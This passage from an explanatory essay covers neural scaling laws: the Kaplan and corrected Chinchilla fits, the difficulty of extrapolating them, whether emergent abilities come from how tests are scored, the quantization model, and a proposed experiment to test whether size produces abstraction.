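Because the exponent is so small, the loss falls slowly as parameters are added. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16 percent, and halving it would take about 9,000 times as many. The number and width of the layers made little difference, as a network with six wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

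They also tested the networks, which were trained on web pages, on books and encyclopedia articles. Loss on these was higher than on web pages by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. This is a kind of generalization, but it is much easier than completing "wo fe" after training on other syllables, because books and web pages share most of their words and grammar.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, since nobody can predict every next word. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) therefore used a formula with a floor, known as the Chinchilla law after a model in the paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

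L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

where D is the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is the floor, the second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. With unlimited data the third term disappears, and the two laws can be compared:

| Tenfold increase in parameters | Cut in loss, 2020 law | Cut in loss, corrected Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|
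| 100 million to 1 billion | 16% | 17% |
| 70 billion to 700 billion | 16% | 2% |

The scaling laws make similar predictions for networks with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, near the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but their predictions differ widely for much larger networks.

A 2 percent cut in loss could still matter a great deal for abstraction. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on an abstract rule, and enlarging the network cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. This lowers the average loss by only 0.004, which is easy to miss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar criticism of forecasts based on average loss, and adds that no simple formula fits the improvement on every task.

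The revised law also changed how developers divide training computation between network size and data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reports that the 2020 law recommended increasing the number of parameters as computation to the power 0.73, while the later law recommended a power of 0.50. With a thousand times as much computation, a developer would build a network about 155 times as large under the first law and 32 times as large under the second. Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and using networks small enough for this to matter.

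Chinchilla was trained to test the new advice. It had 70 billion parameters and used as much training computation as Gopher, a model with 280 billion, but trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, so ranking the two models by size would have given the wrong order.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, have since found that the Chinchilla law errs when a network is very large for its data or very small for it. The law adds the effects of size and data, as though neither depended on the other. Their measurements show that extra parameters help more when there is also extra data, so they raise the sum of the two terms to a further power k:

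L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

On the researchers' own training runs, the average error for networks far beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. The two laws' recommended ratios of text to parameters come to differ by up to a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest models. The interaction also means that size has no single effect, even on loss, because its effect depends on how much data the network gets.

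### Curves that fit equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. Standard fitting software returns one curve. They searched for others that fit the same training runs at least as well, then extended all of them to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. On four collections of real runs, the curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. On artificial data, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75.

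Scaling curves are hard to extrapolate partly because the floor, the level a curve approaches as networks grow, is hard to estimate. Over the measured range, a curve that improves slowly toward a low floor can look almost the same as one that improves quickly toward a high floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted a separate curve to each sample of small networks. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely.

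Forecasts can still succeed. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of the open Delphi models, reports that the developers published a forecast before training their largest model. The forecast, based on runs that used 300 times less computation, came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. Delphi is also one of the four collections in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such divergent curves.

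These results conflict less than they seem to, because the curves are flat. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, 14 times as much training computation would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by only about 3 percent. A forecast can therefore be close on loss but far off on the computation needed to reach it.

The Delphi developers also kept the same training recipe at every size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that changes in the data or the training method can change the curve. Developers of the strongest models often make such changes, so an old curve is a poor guide to their next model.

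### Saying in advance what will appear

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims about these curves. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on new text falls as a power law of training computation. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls.

The weak hypothesis is easy to test, because a flattening curve would refute it. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting by itself, because few people would care about loss if it were unrelated to what models can do. The strong hypothesis is interesting, but they argue that nobody can refute it in its present form, because its advocates don't say which abilities will appear or when. If a model fails a test, an advocate can always reply that a larger one will pass.

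Compression is supposed to connect the two hypotheses. A network can't predict text it hasn't seen just by storing its training data, so it has to find compact regularities. On this view, the most compact description of the text would be a model of whatever produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that networks sometimes learn such a model. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board that affected its choice of moves. But they see little work on whether trained networks become simpler as their loss falls. Counting parameters doesn't answer this, because even sin(ωx), which has one adjustable number, can sort any number of suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way.

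Skeptics can also be too quick to treat a failure as permanent. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it got one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM later scored above chance without the suggested changes. It did so with 540 billion parameters, after a version with 62 billion had failed.

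This is better evidence that size matters than most comparisons of commercial models, because the two versions of PaLM seem to have trained on similar amounts of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which implies about 800 billion tokens for each version. Still, scoring above chance on word meanings is weak evidence of abstraction, and one model of each size is a small sample.

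Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers publish their predictions before training and use several measures. The Delphi developers do some of this, since they also forecast scores on three standard tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. But a correct forecast of a mathematics score doesn't show whether the model will reach it by applying rules or by recalling similar problems.

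### How gradual progress can look like a jump

The idea that abilities appear unexpectedly comes largely from the paper by Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Smaller versions of GPT-3 did very poorly at three-digit addition and subtraction, but performance improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters on the same test, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Wei and colleagues said that better data could lower such thresholds.

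In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent and the model gets each step right with probability p, it succeeds with probability

p²⁰

Now suppose that each tenfold increase in size halves the error rate per step:

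| Relative size | Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% |

Each step improved at the same steady rate throughout, but someone who tested only the whole task would conclude that the two smallest models lack the ability and that it appears around the third. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in vision networks by scoring them more harshly. In the smaller Delphi models, too, accuracy stays close to chance while the probability of the right answer steadily rises.

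Wei and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur on tests with a single multiple-choice answer, where the score doesn't depend on getting several steps right in a row.

A smooth measure can mislead too. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On four-choice questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always gives the first option 100 percent averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model's answers depend on the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses this comparison to defend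 emergent abilities. It argues that a proper measure has to reflect whether a model can distinguish right options from wrong ones, and that some jumps in performance still appear under continuous measures.

Wrong options also make accuracy hard to forecast. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20 to 30 percent while that of one wrong answer rises from 15 to 35 percent, the model now chooses the wrong answer even though it has become better at predicting the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* found this problem across five families of models and 12 tests. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that, for models with up to 17 billion parameters, a simple law describes accuracy well when the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed.

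The metric objection therefore explains some jumps but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, reaches the same conclusion, noting that sharp changes also occur in the loss on individual examples and in internal activity. According to the review, it is an open question which changes in behavior reflect a changed mechanism.

The syllable strings show why we can't answer that question from the shape of a curve. A network that memorizes more and more rows of its table will improve smoothly if the test scores one completion at a time, but will seem to jump if the test requires 20 correct completions in a row. A network that suddenly learns the copying rule may jump on ABA strings, but its curve will look smooth if the test averages scores on hundreds of different rules. According to Berti and colleagues, a flat curve can also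 hide changes, because performance on easy and hard questions may move in opposite directions and cancel out.

### A smooth curve made of steps

The quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed, is a theory of how loss can fall smoothly even if a network learns each skill abruptly. In this model, the network learns many separate skills, starting with the most often used, and each skill lowers the loss only on the tokens that require it.

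For a simple case, suppose the share of tokens that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². The loss that remains after the network has learned the first n skills is then proportional to

1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + 1/(n+3)² + … ≈ 1/n

After the network learns ten skills, about 0.1 remains. After a hundred, about 0.01 remains, and after a thousand, about 0.001. The remainder follows a power law even though the network either has each skill or lacks it. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an exponent of 0.076 would require the shares to fall much more slowly, as 1/k^1.076.

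The theory doesn't specify what the skills are. One might be a rule that works for any syllable, and another might be the name of a river. The theory does imply that a model will learn a rarely needed abstraction late, and that a developer could get the model to learn it sooner by making it more common in the training data.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed the steps directly in a small transformer trained to turn 16 random bits into 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on whether a particular set of three input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The overall loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the network learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. The steps are easy to see with only 16 outputs, but with millions of skills they would blend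 into a smooth curve.

They also studied real language models from the Pythia series, with ten models at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten models at each size started from different random parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of numbers. Only some of the smaller models learned to do this, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

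Averaging scores across networks can be misleading. If five of ten networks always succeed and five always fail, the average score is 50 percent, but no network succeeds half the time. A smooth rise in the average with size may mean that a growing share of networks has found the same mechanism.

To identify that mechanism, Baherwani and colleagues compared each model just before and just after it learned the task. Some attention heads had gone from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on particular tokens. One kind attended to the token just before the current one, and another to the earlier token that the model had to copy. The researchers pasted the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier model and changed nothing else. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the network had been nearly ready for the task.

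In larger networks, the right attention patterns appeared sooner and more reliably. But the smaller networks that failed did not always lack room for these patterns, since others of the same size succeeded. In the 16-bit task, when the researchers biased the attention heads toward the right inputs, the network learned almost immediately without any extra parameters. At least in these tasks, the difficulty was in finding the solution.

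### The same loss, different abilities

Two Pythia models of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, normally reach almost the same average loss, but one may be able to continue a repeated string while the other can't. Li and Webb's networks likewise reached the same accuracy by different mechanisms.

Hong Liu and colleagues tested this more systematically in 2022. They used simplified languages for which they knew the lowest possible loss, and compared networks that had all reached it. Larger networks did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, and networks that kept training after their loss stopped falling did better than those whose training ended there. This is some of the best evidence that size can improve what a network learns, beyond lowering its loss. A scaling curve may not show this improvement at all, since it plots only the loss, which was the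 same for all these networks.

In ordinary language models, loss often predicts test scores well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* proposes defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears rather than by the model's size. But according to Berti and colleagues, loss can completely fail to predict ability on out-of-distribution tests, which matter most for abstraction.

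A low score at a given loss doesn't always mean the ability is absent, either. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Charlie Snell and colleagues in which a little extra training brought out abilities that smaller models had seemed to lack. But the extra training changes the network, so researchers have to determine whether it revealed the ability or created it.

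### What grows along with size

Successive commercial models differ in much more than their number of parameters, and the other changes can produce the same rise in scores:

| What also changes | How it can look like an effect of size | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and diversity of data | The newer model has encountered more combinations and rules | The training text and its order |
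| Reinforcement learning | The newer model has practiced solving problems | All training after the first stage |
| Test-time computation | The newer model tries and rejects more answers | The number of tokens it may write |
| Tools and harness | Software searches, remembers or checks answers for the model | The software and what it may do |
| Contamination | Test questions, or close copies, were in the training text | Problems made after training, or training text that researchers can search |

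Extra computation or a different harness can have a large effect on a score, even when the trained network stays the same. Extra computation raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 by 12 points, and a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by far more.

Contamination is especially hard to separate from size. A larger network can memorize more, so it may gain more from leaked answers than a smaller one trained on the same text. Holding the text fixed therefore isn't enough, because greater size could still raise the score through memorization rather than abstraction. Some of these factors also interact. For instance, reinforcement learning may teach a model to make better use of long written reasoning, so the two together can raise scores by more than the sum of their separate gains.

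Scaling laws for loss avoid several of these problems, since researchers usually measure loss without tools or written reasoning. But they don't avoid the effect of data, because developers who follow the Chinchilla law increase the training text along with the parameters, and more text is usually more varied.

### An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

Methods for a much better test already exist. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* combines several of them to study whether a network represents who did what to whom, which distinguishes "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". It trains networks of several sizes from scratch, measures how much of this information a linear decoder can read, and switches off neurons to check whether the network depends on them.

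A test of the ABA rule, or of a harder one, could follow the same approach:

1. **Vary one factor.** Train networks of several sizes on the same text, with the best learning rate for each size and several random starts. In a second series, keep the size and the number of tokens fixed and vary only the number of different rules and combinations in the text.
2. **Predict the internal change.** Before training, publish the size or the level of diversity at which the network should begin to represent roles separately from their fillers, and how researchers will measure this.
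3. **Intervene.** Swap the activity for the two roles, as Li and Webb did, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Also paste the activity into an earlier version of the network that can't yet do the task.
4. **Test out of distribution.** Use syllables, positions and sentence structures that a search of the training text shows to be absent, and report the results separately for each kind of novelty.

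Researchers should also compare a large network early in training with a small one that reaches the same loss later. If only the large network has the mechanism, the effect of size on loss can't explain the difference.

The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Larger networks form the mechanism on the same text, and smaller ones don't even with longer training | Size matters in its own right |
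| Networks of every size form it once the text is diverse enough | Data diversity matters more than size |
| Only large networks with diverse text form it | Size and diversity are both necessary in this setting |
| The loss keeps falling but no network forms it | Size has not been enough within the range tested |

After the last result, someone could still claim that an even larger network would succeed. For the experiment to test the sufficiency claim fairly, the claim's advocates would have to name in advance a size at which they would accept failure. Skeptics would also have to agree in advance which internal change and which new cases would count as abstraction.
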